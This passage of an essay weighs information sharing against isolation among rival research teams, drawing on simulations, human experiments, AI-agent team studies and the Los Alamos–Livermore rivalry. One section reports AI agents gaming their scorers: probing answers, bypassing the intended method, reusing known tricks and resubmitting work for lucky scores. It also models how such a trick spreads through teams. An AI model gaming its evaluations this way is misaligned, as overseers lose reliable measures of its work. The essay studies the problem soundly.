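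In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that a group could preserve variety without a firewall, and so keep somebody testing, if its members started with extreme beliefs, because they would need a lot of evidence to change their minds. Combining extreme beliefs with a firewall backfired, because the researchers went on disagreeing indefinitely, and variety helps a group only if it eventually ends.

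His real-world example was research on stomach ulcers. Some nineteenth-century researchers suspected bacteria, but the field dropped the idea in the mid-twentieth century and concentrated on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The case shows that a field can neglect a good theory for decades, but it does not establish that freer communication caused the neglect.

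### How narrow the conditions are

Zollman's result became well known among philosophers, and some took it as evidence that scientists should communicate less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated his simulations with different parameter values and found that the benefit of isolation was usually small or absent.

In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher tested 1,000 cases per round. With so small a difference, the new treatment will by chance succeed in fewer than half the cases in about 46% of such batches, which makes it look worse than the old one. The share of misleading batches falls to about 25% if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and to about 3% if it works 53% of the time.

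The benefit of isolation fell accordingly. With six researchers and a success rate of 51%, the ring settled on the better treatment only about two percentage points more often than the fully connected group. At 53% or above, Rosenstock and colleagues found effectively no difference.

A larger group also needed isolation less, because it collected more evidence. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the ring was right every time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group, a delay few organizations would accept to gain less than one percentage point.

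Isolation can even do harm under other assumptions about how researchers behave. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a model in which people sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they did so 5% of the time, the ring performed better, but at 35% the fully connected group did. If everyone keeps trying both options, unlucky early results cannot end the search, so there is little reason to withhold evidence. Well-connected groups also did better in another model, in which some agents only wanted to promote their own view.

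Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that a group always has a better remedy than cutting contact. It can run larger trials or add researchers. If it can do neither, evidence is scarce and the group needs what others have learned. They recommend having some people test options they do not currently favour.

Their criticism is stronger against advice for science as a whole than against firewalls between a few teams. The benefit of isolation appeared in small groups with little data and options of similar quality, and an organization with two or three expensive projects may well be in that situation. But unlike Zollman's scientists, the organization has a manager. Like the coordinator in the box example, the manager can separate information from choice, by sharing the bad results with everyone and still paying one team to continue with the new treatment for another round. This fails if the team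 stops believing in the treatment and works on it half-heartedly, which a firewall might prevent.

### Experiments with people

Real people may copy less readily than simulated agents, or more cleverly. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, tested this in online experiments with groups of sixteen. Players chose points on a map to drill for oil without knowing where the good wells were. They could see where their neighbours in the network had drilled and how much those neighbours had earned. Mason and Watts designed the map to favour slow communication, but players in networks that spread information quickly earned more on average.

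This is evidence against Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but weaker than it first appears. According to Herrmann and colleagues, Mason and Watts found no significant difference between networks in the chance of finding the best well, and the problem may have been too easy or too hard for the network to matter. Average earnings are also a poor measure for an organization that will keep only one result. Zollman's 2025 survey lists the experiment among several consistent with a benefit from limiting information, but the experiment's main finding suggests the opposite.

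Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, distinguished between the average result and the best one. They asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and let them revise their routes over several rounds. They randomly assigned each group to one of three conditions, in which members saw their partners' routes all the time, only in certain rounds, or never.

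Groups in constant contact had better routes on average than groups with no contact, because people with poor routes copied better ones. But the groups in constant contact found the shortest possible route less often, because they explored less. Constant contact therefore suits an organization that will use every team's product, as sharing did in the earlier model of hidden flaws. Groups with occasional contact did well on both measures. Their routes improved most in the rounds when members could see each other's work after a period apart, because by then they had found different routes. Managers can alternate periods of separate work and sharing in a project, although rivals may have reasons to hold back what they know.

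Both experiments gave strangers short puzzles with little at stake. In *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) report an experiment in which programmers competed to solve a real problem from computational biology. Under one set of rules, contestants could see and reuse each other's entries during the contest, while under another they could see them only after it ended.

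Early disclosure made the programmers more efficient at improving existing approaches, but they experimented less and explored a narrower range of methods. It also weakened the reward for being first with a good idea, because a rival could build on it before the contest ended. The result fits the simulations fairly well and comes from skilled people competing on a difficult task. But the contest had a single problem that was scored automatically, so contestants could see at once which entries were worth copying.

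Many of the other laboratory experiments that Zollman's survey covers also used landscape problems, and limiting information improved the group's performance only in some cases, by encouraging people to try different things. According to Herrmann and colleagues, two small-group studies from the 1950s had conflicting results on how the effect of open communication depends on a problem's complexity. One found that it reduced errors on simple problems and made no difference on the most complex ones, while the other found that it made no difference on simple problems and reduced errors on complex ones. Researchers have recently begun to study the same question with groups of AI agents, which they can run more often and under tighter control.

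### When contact helps a search

Contact between teams does little harm when the problem is easy, and separation helps most when it is moderately difficult, but usually nobody can measure the difficulty beforehand. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that scientists cannot know how close two theories are in quality before comparing them. If separate teams keep arriving at the same solution, the problem may be easy, but the teams may also have learned the same misleading method. A manager can check by asking one team to try a different method.

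A short deadline favours contact when teams improve their solutions over many rounds, because good solutions spread at once and the benefits of separate exploration arrive late. But it favours variety when each team can make only one attempt. The eight searchers who all opened the same box did badly partly because they had no second turn. If they had had eight turns and moved on to the next-best box after each failure, they would have found the prize 85.9% of the time without ever splitting up. This strategy works only if a failure is obvious. In Zollman's example, the failed trials were misleading, so moving on was a mistake.

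The cost of an attempt can also reverse the answer. Suppose that each searcher who opens a box spends a tenth of the prize's value. Eight searchers who follow their own clues find the prize 83.2% of the time but spend 80% of its value, which leaves an average profit of 3.2%. If they pool their clues, they can open fewer boxes:

| Boxes opened, best first | Chance of finding the prize | Average profit, as a share of the prize |
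|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 32.8% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 27.1% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 5.9% |

Opening two boxes is best, and the searchers can identify the right two only by sharing what they know. If opening a box cost only a twentieth of the prize, opening six would be best. Organizations therefore have reason to share information early, particularly about failures, when attempts are expensive or dangerous. When attempts are cheap, an organization can keep many teams working on different ideas. Nelson's argument for parallel prototypes also assumed that they were cheap compared with the finished aircraft.

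The selector's judgment also matters. Suppose that, instead of learning at once whether a box contains the prize, each searcher brings back a closed box and a selector must choose one. With probability *s* she can tell which box contains the prize, if any does. Otherwise she picks one at random. If the searchers followed their own clues, she finds the prize with probability 0.2 + 0.632*s*. If they all chose the pooled best guess, her chance is 38.3% whatever *s* is, so following separate clues is better only if *s* is above about 0.29. The coordinator's eight different boxes are better than separate clues only if *s* is above about 0.77, because at least seven of the eight are always empty.

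A poor test also makes copying more dangerous. The simulated agents on a landscape always knew which solution was better, so they never moved to a worse one. The teams in the imagined AI project might do so, because the flawed method may score higher. If the teams have to see each other's scores, the leaders could at least require them to keep using different methods until they have a test that can detect the flaw.

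## Experiments with isolated and communicating AI agents

Researchers can give copies of one AI model the same problem many times, with the same tools and instructions, and change only whether the copies may communicate. Running the experiment with people would cost too much if it required hundreds of groups to work for a full day on a hard problem.

The agents, like those in the programming experiments, are language models that can write and run code. In most of these experiments, each agent has its own workspace and communicates with the others through a shared forum, where any agent can post findings and read the others' posts. The selector is an automatic scorer, a program that checks each submitted solution and returns a number. On most of these tasks it is close to a perfect selector, because the researchers want only a high score.

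### Small teams, lone agents and one large team

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which used more than 8,000 agent runs. The twelve tasks included writing fast code for graphics chips and completing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Nearly all the agents worked for twelve hours, and all those in the main experiment used the same mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B.

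Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use 100 agents: alone, in ten teams of ten, or in a single team. Each team had its own forum, which other teams could not see. No agent had an assigned role. Members were asked to post clear successes and failures, with the exact change and the score it earned, but they could ignore the forum. A post could hold a whole solution, so warnings, methods and finished code passed freely within a team.

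The ten small teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. Wang and colleagues ran the single team of 100 on only four tasks, and the small teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. The table gives the scores on four of the 12 tasks.

| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of ten (average) | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
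|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify items linked in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Fill gaps in a mathematical proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Locate a source of groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Write a fast program for a graphics chip | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The two columns for ten agents isolate the effect of sharing, since the same number of agents worked for the same time in both. The average team of ten beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. On the groundwater task the average team did slightly worse, but teams' results varied so much that the best of ten teams did far better. On the graphics-chip task in the table, almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little to share.

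The evidence against the large team is weaker. Wang and colleagues ran it only once or twice per task. Its forum held thousands of posts, but the index listed only unread posts and the newest 100, so crowding on the forum may explain some of the team's poor performance. The results for small teams also come from just ten or eleven teams per task, so one lucky team could considerably raise the figures in the last column.

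The result was weaker with a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams of ten did better than lone agents on three of eight tasks, one of them by only 2% at the full budget. On the other five, lone agents roughly matched the teams or did slightly better. Lone agents already scored close to the maximum on tasks that were easy for this model.

### The average and the spread

Picking the best of several attempts helps only if the attempts differ. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, a run chosen at random scores 5.4 on average, while the better of two chosen at random scores 7.1. Wang and colleagues use a formula for this gain. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures their spread. The expected best of *N* independent attempts is then:

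expected best = μ + σ × *a*(*N*)

Here *a*(*N*) is the expected highest of *N* random draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It rises quickly at first and then very slowly:

| Number of attempts, *N* | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*(*N*) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

On the network task, a lone agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten scored 79.0 on average with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula therefore predicts:

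- 100 lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. Selection added about 30 points for the lone agents and 13 for the teams, but the teams started 27 points higher.

A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it cannot benefit from choosing the best of several. This is mainly why the large team lost on a task in which agents reconstruct what lies underground from gravity measurements. It scored 27.5, above the average of 22.3 for teams of ten, but the best of the ten small teams scored 34.6 and the best of 100 lone agents scored 33.1.

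Teams of ten agents did not always do best. Wang and colleagues also ran two teams of 50 agents on the network task, and both reached the maximum score of 100. With smaller budgets, teams of three to five did best on the groundwater and proof tasks.

The formula predicted which side would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It fails when scores are far from a bell curve. On a task about placing advertisements on a grid, some lone agents did very badly, which widened the spread of scores without improving the best ones. Because the formula counts a wider spread as an advantage, it wrongly predicted that the lone agents would win. A manager who adds an erratic team to a project benefits only if that team sometimes does unusually well.

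With two rival teams, selecting the better one gains little. If their scores are independent, the better one is expected to score 0.56σ above the average. If the scores have a correlation *c*, the gain is 0.56σ × √(1 − *c*), which falls to 0.40σ at a correlation of 0.5 and to zero if the two always score the same. Full sharing would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the average by more than 0.56σ, even if it made the teams identical.

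The closest comparison of sharing and isolation used pairs of agents on the network task. After six hours, pairs that shared a forum scored 57.4 on average, and the better of two lone agents scored 57.6. Sharing raised the average score about as much as picking the better of two separate attempts did, so neither arrangement had an advantage with two agents.

### What the agents did with the forum

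The forum posts show both useful coordination and rapid copying. On the groundwater task, agents in 86% of the teams began to announce which test they would try next, so that nobody else would waste a turn on it. In one team of nine on the same task, six agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight finished with the same score. On the groundwater and network tasks, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed.

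In another groundwater team, two agents disagreed about whether to change one of the settings. A third agent ran a single test and then told the whole team to stop exploring that change. This saved time, but if the test had been misleading, all five agents would have stopped exploring the change because of it, as the researchers in Zollman's model did after an unlucky early result. If there had been ten separate teams, the other nine would not have known about the decision.

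Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to nine workers and collected their reports. The workers could not communicate with each other. These teams did worse than forum teams, and even lone agents, on all three reported tasks. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average forum team. Workers spent time waiting for instructions, and findings could spread only through the manager.

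This complicates the case for a coordinator like the one in Nakajima's sixteen-box example, whose work took no time or resources. A manager who has to approve every step of a twelve-hour search can use more time and resources than better coordination is worth. Assigning each agent a starting direction and then leaving it alone would avoid most of that overhead.

### Different models reading each other's solutions

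In each of these comparisons, all the agents ran the same model, so they had limited variety to lose. An organization might instead mix models in the hope that they will find different solutions. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimization problems. Each model had the best score on at least one problem, and every single-model team scored zero on at least one.

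Ann and colleagues then had the agents read each other's complete solutions and revise their own. The average distance between the agents' solutions fell from 0.315 before the exchange to 0.229 after it. Most of the loss of variety happened in a single round. The table shows how several procedures changed the final score (on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with independent attempts by the same kind of team.

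| Procedure | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents revise a solution one after another | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One agent solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents debate each other's solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Agents propose separately, then one combines the proposals | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Reading each other's complete solutions helped teams made up of copies of one model, but teams of different models did worse than they would have without the exchange. Part of the difference arises because independent attempts by different models are harder to improve on, since one of the models is likely to suit the problem. The procedure in the last row kept proposals separate until a final step, in which one agent was supposed to combine them. On five of seven problems, that agent copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time, so it mostly selected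 proposals rather than combining them.

Criticism from a different model helped when the fault was easy to find. In the knapsack problem, an agent must choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A critic can add up the weights and suggest an item to remove. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid answer in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for teams using one model. Another problem required a set of numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. A critic must search through many combinations to find a fault in such a set. The mixed teams produced no valid answers in 10 runs, while the single-model teams produced 6. This fits the earlier argument that a shared finding is more useful when the receiver can check it.

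Most of these comparisons used only five runs per condition. The apparent benefit of mixing models also depended heavily on one problem, for which GPT-4o always gave the same simple answer, which happened to score well. Without this problem, the estimated benefit falls from 0.188 to 0.014, which could be chance. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best current ones. They also exchanged solutions over only a few rounds, whereas the agents in Wang and colleagues' forums had hours to improve what they copied. Those agents copied each other constantly and still outperformed lone agents, so a loss of variety does not always outweigh what agents learn from each other.

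### Research agents with different starting points

Two studies at Anthropic gave agents open research problems, including some much like the work of the rival AI teams. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to work out how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training examples. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as one trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

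That result came from agents that each received a different, loosely described research direction. Wen and colleagues compared them with nine agents that chose their own directions. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with assigned directions kept exploring different families, improved faster and ended with a higher score.

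The groups in this comparison had different starting directions, but agents in both could use a forum and download each other's code. The comparison therefore cannot show whether communication caused the crowding. The model's own tendencies probably contributed. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any agent began work, and this pool also leaned heavily towards self-training. Separate copies of one model may therefore choose the same method without any contact.

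In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had groups of five agents develop training methods to reduce each of ten faults in a small model, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Giving the five agents different ideas supplied by human researchers did not improve the results. The agents' ideas became only slightly less varied over time, and their variety had no clear relation to the scores.

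Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The August agents used a newer model and started with a shared survey of earlier research. They also received specific ideas, while the directions that worked in April were vague. Wen and colleagues had found during development that agents did worse with specific ideas than with vague directions, because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice.

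The August agents did converge on how to train the model. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained it on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published research on each fault, which all the agents had read. A firewall between the agents would not remove that shared influence.

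Chen and colleagues also tested sharing directly, though only on sycophancy. The best method achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it. They ran each condition once and call the result suggestive. In their separate test of the literature survey, the baseline, which included the survey, achieved 29.4%. The two baselines, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the results with and without the forum, so chance could account for the forum's apparent benefit.

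### When isolated agents repeat each other

If copies of a model have the same habits, a forum can increase variety by letting each agent see what others have already done. Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*. They gave sixteen GPT-4o agents large datasets on cancer patients and asked for new, well-supported findings, without setting a particular question. In one condition, the agents shared an archive of accepted papers and could invite each other to collaborate. In the other, each agent could draw only on its own earlier work.

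The isolated agents drifted towards a narrow set of topics, and almost half of their findings overlapped substantially. The agents that shared an archive spread out over more topics, and their 25 top-ranked findings contained no duplicates. An expert also rated those findings as newer and better.

The task helps explain why sharing had the opposite effect here. Agents seeking the highest score have a reason to copy the leader, but these agents were looking for something new, so they had a reason to avoid what was already in the archive. The reviewing agents scored papers for originality and could search the archive, which probably kept repeats out of the top 25. Liu and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of the archive from that of collaboration, because the isolated agents lost both. The study also relied on a single expert to rate the findings. Even so, the result weakens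 the assumption that isolated agents will come up with different ideas.

Isolated agents also did much worse than communicating agents on unfamiliar puzzles. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it seldom wins these games, so any benefit from communication would be easier to see. Teams of five communicating agents completed 8.0% of their games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five isolated agents. It took 33 isolated agents to match a team of five. All 64 isolated attempts at one game failed, while teams of five completed it 65% of the time.

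These games consist of levels, so when an agent clears one, it has found something that clearly works and that other agents can use immediately. Park and colleagues think communication helped because agents could verify progress in this way. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks where feedback does not reliably rank partial solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two isolated ones. Isolated agents also led on ARC-AGI-3 while each agent had done little work, because communication takes time before it helps.

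Park and colleagues let the agents share, but each agent had to claim an approach that differed from those already taken. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then had to keep one meaningful variation of its own. The agents' success is therefore evidence for combining sharing with rules against convergence. That success was also concentrated in a few games, as the teams of five only ever completed 4 of the 25.

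Communication helped least in an experiment on fitting formulas to data. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, allowed 50 calls to a small Qwen model for each of 100 problems and, in most conditions, divided the calls among five agents. When each agent read the latest answer from one neighbour in a ring, the typical error was about twice as large as for isolated agents. Agents in the ring produced a median of 2 different formulas per problem, compared with 8.5 for isolated agents. Shi and colleagues found no clear benefit or harm when all agents saw each other's answers, or when they communicated through one central agent.

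Running more separate searches improved results the most. Ten isolated agents with five calls each had about a fifth of the typical error of one agent with 50 calls. But the model was poor at the task. Even with ten searches, the chosen formula beat a constant guess on only 38 of the 100 problems, so agents seldom had a good formula to share. On a set of 41 problems, a newer model also did worse with the ring.

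Shi and colleagues then changed the rule for picking the final answer, using the same records of the agents' work. When the selector could choose the best-fitting formula from any round, teams whose agents all saw each other's work did slightly better than isolated agents, though the difference could be due to chance. When it could choose only from the last round, those teams did clearly worse. Whether sharing or separation does better can therefore depend on whether earlier attempts are kept.

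### Flaws that the scorer accepts

Apart from the cancer study, these experiments measured success mainly with automatic tests. None measured whether communication spreads flaws that the visible test misses, which is the danger in the imagined AI project. They show, however, that agents look for flaws in the tests themselves. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak teacher as intended.

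The agents could have passed these tricks on through the forum, but nobody counted how often they did. Wang and colleagues excluded runs that used a known trick on two of the graphics-chip tasks. That made the comparison of legitimate performance fairer, but it also removed the runs that could have shown a trick spreading. Chen and colleagues hid one test from their agents, checked all 1,601 methods for cheating, and confirmed it in 39. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance.

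A stricter test can also change the ranking of procedures for organizing a team. Ann and colleagues scored final solutions with tests that the agents had not seen while working. On three of nine problems, the procedures ranked differently on these hidden tests than on the visible test.

An invented example shows why the missing measurement matters. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding a trick that fools the scorer and earns the highest score. Every teammate who hears of the trick copies it, and no agent keeps its earlier solutions.

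| Arrangement | Top-scoring solution uses the trick | Average share of agents using the trick | Every solution uses the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lone agents | 63% | 1% | almost never |
| Ten teams of ten | 63% | 10% | almost never |
| One team of 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

If researchers choose the final solution by its score alone, separating the agents gives no protection. Making many attempts is part of the problem, because a single agent would have produced a tainted result only 1% of the time. Separation helps if someone later applies a better test to all the solutions, because lone agents and small teams will almost always have produced at least one sound solution. The example assumes that agents copy a trick whenever they see it. If some of them recognized it and warned the researchers, the large team might be the safest arrangement. Researchers could test this by planting a trick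 that raises the visible score but fails a hidden test, then counting how many agents adopt it and how many report it.

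## Partial barriers and the incentives of rivals

An organization that wants neither a complete firewall nor free exchange can control what information its teams share, when they share it, and who passes it on. Two teams might share everything once, halfway through the project, or share only their failures. They might never speak to each other but both answer to an inspector who sees all their work. Any of these arrangements can break down, and teams competing for the same bonus or budget often have a reason to undermine them.

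### Working apart first

The simplest partial barrier is temporary. Each team works alone until a fixed date, and then the teams show each other their work.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, tested this on a small scale by asking groups of four students to think of new products. The group worked together for half an hour under one procedure, while under the other its members worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. Groups whose members first worked alone produced more and better ideas, and were better at telling which of their ideas were good. Building on another member's idea, a standard rule of brainstorming, did not lead to more or better ideas.

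These students belonged to one group, had no reason to hide anything, and could describe an idea in a minute. The result is therefore only suggestive for rival teams with large projects, though it fits the experiments in which people's solutions improved most just after a period apart.

In a large project, the hard part is choosing when the teams should exchange information. If the exchange comes too early, the team that is behind may drop a promising design before learning what it can do. If it comes too late, a team that learns of a flaw may have no time or money left to fix it. Warnings that one team could have given in the first month also have to wait for the exchange. The leaders can reduce this delay by letting teams report dangerous failures immediately and holding back only the designs.

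After the exchange, the teams' opinions are also no longer independent. Leaders who want two opinions on whether a method is safe should have each team write down its own before the exchange, like the two radiologists.

### Islands with occasional migration

Programmers have run into the same problem in evolutionary computing, which searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. The program scores a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst, and makes new ones by slightly changing the better ones or combining parts of two. Copies of one good candidate can soon fill the population, and the program then explores only variations on it.

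The island method divides the population into several smaller ones that evolve separately, and from time to time the program copies a few candidates from each island to a neighbouring one. This slows convergence. Suppose that copies of the best candidate double in number every generation, and so fill a single population of 1,000 in about ten generations. If the population is instead divided into a ring of ten islands of 100, and each island sends its best candidate to the next one every 50 generations, the leading candidate fills its own island in about seven generations but needs more than 400 to reach the last one, where a better candidate may have evolved by then.

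With too much migration, the islands behave like one population. If they sent candidates every generation, copies of the leading candidate would fill all ten islands in about 16 generations. With too little migration, each island is a small search that soon runs out of variety. One island may find a good first half of a solution and another a good second half, but no candidate will combine them.

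The best migration rate depends on the problem, and programmers usually find it by running the program many times, which an organization with one project cannot do. The program also copies the best candidate faithfully from one island to another, whereas a team may send its rival something less useful and keep the best for itself. The small teams of AI agents that each shared their own forum but could not see other teams' forums were like islands with no migration.

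### Warnings through a referee

The leaders can limit what information passes between teams instead of when it passes. They might allow teams to share reports of failures but not designs. However, a team that receives a warning tends to ask about the design that failed.

A referee can keep the two teams from having that conversation. She looks for defects in both teams' work and tells each team only about its own. If one team finds a flaw, she can check whether the other team's system has it too. This avoids a problem in the imagined AI project, where the first team could not find out whether its warning was needed without breaching the firewall.

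The referee may also have blind spots that affect both teams. In the earlier model of two teams, each system had a serious flaw with probability 0.2, so both were flawed in 4% of projects. Suppose the referee recognizes half of all kinds of flaw, and the teams repair whatever she reports. If the two systems have different flaws whenever both are flawed, both remain flawed in 1% of projects. If they have the same flaw, she catches it in both or in neither, so both remain flawed in 2%. The remaining failures are correlated in that case, but the organization is still safer than it was without her.

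Bad advice from the referee is a greater danger. In the case with the 2% risk, she might sometimes persuade both teams to make a "repair" that ruins their systems. If this happens in more than about one project in fifty, the organization would do better without her, at least if it has a selector who can recognize a sound system.

Her questions can leak information as well. If she asks a team whether it has checked a particular setting, the team may guess that its rival had trouble there. After months of seeing both designs, she may also come to prefer one approach and steer both teams towards it without meaning to.

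The teams will be less open with her if she helps to choose the winner. The leaders can keep her separate from the selector and give each team time to fix a defect before anyone else hears about it. But if a team leaves a serious defect in place, she has to tell the selector, and the teams should know this from the start.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

Los Alamos and Livermore, two American weapons laboratories, have competed and checked each other's work since the 1950s. Each designs the nuclear part of warheads, while a third laboratory, Sandia, designs the other components, such as the radar and the firing system. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), written by a committee of experts at Congress's request, examines how this competition and review worked. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees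 all three laboratories.

The government founded Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos and told it to pursue different designs. Livermore's first few designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, failed. Its designs began to succeed in 1955, and the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. When a test fell short of expectations, the three weapons laboratories shared the results so that all of them could look for the flaw. In one famous case, Livermore had begun preliminary tests of an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion before Los Alamos showed that it could not work.

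The committee credits the competition with producing much smaller and lighter warheads and safer explosives. That is plausible, but nobody knows what a single laboratory with both budgets would have achieved.

Until 1992, designers could explode a device and see whether it worked, so the government was a fairly good selector. In the earlier model, a good selector gains less from sharing. When the United States stopped nuclear testing, the laboratories had to rely on simulations and old test data, and they began to review each other's work more often and more formally. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the study committee, told a hearing that such review had also increased earlier, after Livermore's first three tests failed (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016).

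The two laboratories use different computer codes and physics models. For example, each has developed its own equation of state for plutonium, which describes how the metal's pressure depends on its density and temperature. The National Academies explain that when simulations built on different assumptions give similar results, both laboratories tend to trust them. When the results differ, the two staffs look for the reason. They have settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium by examining how well each equation fitted the data. This made the simulations less uncertain, but it also left fewer differences that might expose a shared mistake later.

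Since 2008 the directors have used a procedure called the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. The director responsible for a warhead names the issues that worry him, and a team at the other laboratory assesses them with its own models and methods. The team reports directly to him, and he considers its findings and his own designers' response when he writes his annual assessment of the weapon.

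This procedure is close to the referee design, except that the reviewers come from the rival laboratory and the two technical teams fully share their methods and results. Current and former directors told the committee that it works because there is no winner or loser. No funding depends on the outcome, so reviewers have little reason to exaggerate faults, or designers to deny them.

In a more demanding version in the 1990s, two separate teams each spent years reassessing the W76, a submarine missile warhead, including its design and whole test history. The laboratories later replaced this with smaller, less formal reviews, which people considered less cumbersome.

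### What the reviews achieved

Each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, and about half involve nobody from outside. The National Academies found few reviews that led to a major change of course, and suggest that the most important benefit may come before the review begins, when designers repeat their calculations and notice their own mistakes. If so, a review could provide much of its benefit even when the reviewers say nothing afterwards. An organization could then have a referee examine both teams and pass on very little.

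Outsiders did find things that insiders had missed. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, noticed a mathematical error in the basis for a Sandia safety signal that Sandia's internal reviews had overlooked. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages. Both design laboratories adopted it, so any weakness in the method would now affect both.

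The committee looked for problems that reviews had failed to catch and found no clear examples. This is weak evidence that there were none, because without nuclear tests, a flaw that both laboratories overlook may never be discovered.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the 2000s the same laboratories took part in a competition that left lasting resentment. Congress had begun to fund a Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design meant to give more confidence than ageing warheads without requiring nuclear tests. According to the 2006 commentary *Dazed and Confused by RRW Part 4*, the two design laboratories began an 18-month study in May 2005, each with help from Sandia. They submitted preliminary designs in March 2006, and reviews followed in May. Both teams then revised their designs to take account of suggestions from the reviewers and the military customers.

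In a 2006 broadcast on the California public radio station KPBS, Livermore's Bruce Goodwin said his team had started from a single, very conservative design tested in the 1980s. The competing design combined tested elements in new ways. Goodwin said people might see this as a reversal of roles, since Livermore was usually known as the more daring of the two.

Rivalry seems to have made people work harder. Joseph Martz, who led the Los Alamos team, said that people worked nights and weekends and that he had to tell them to go home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb*. But he attributed their enthusiasm to the chance to use skills they had not needed for 20 years.

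The National Academies give two accounts of the review that are hard to reconcile. In the main account, each team critiqued the other's design at a large meeting attended by the designers, their managers, and staff from the Defense Department and NNSA. The teams found substantive improvements to both designs. But because they had to present their criticisms to that audience, and somewhat early in the process, the competition left "deep-seated negative feelings" at both laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. In their formal conclusions, however, the National Academies state that the experts had no opportunity to critique each other's ideas through a review between the laboratories before the final designs went to NNSA and its customers.

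Perhaps the conclusion refers to a private review among scientists, which would have let each team answer criticisms before its customers heard them. The committee recommends this order for future competitions:

1. NNSA puts the requirements and the selection criteria in writing before work begins.
2. The teams review each other's designs.
3. Each team has a chance to answer the criticisms at a technical level.
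4. The teams present their results to people outside NNSA.

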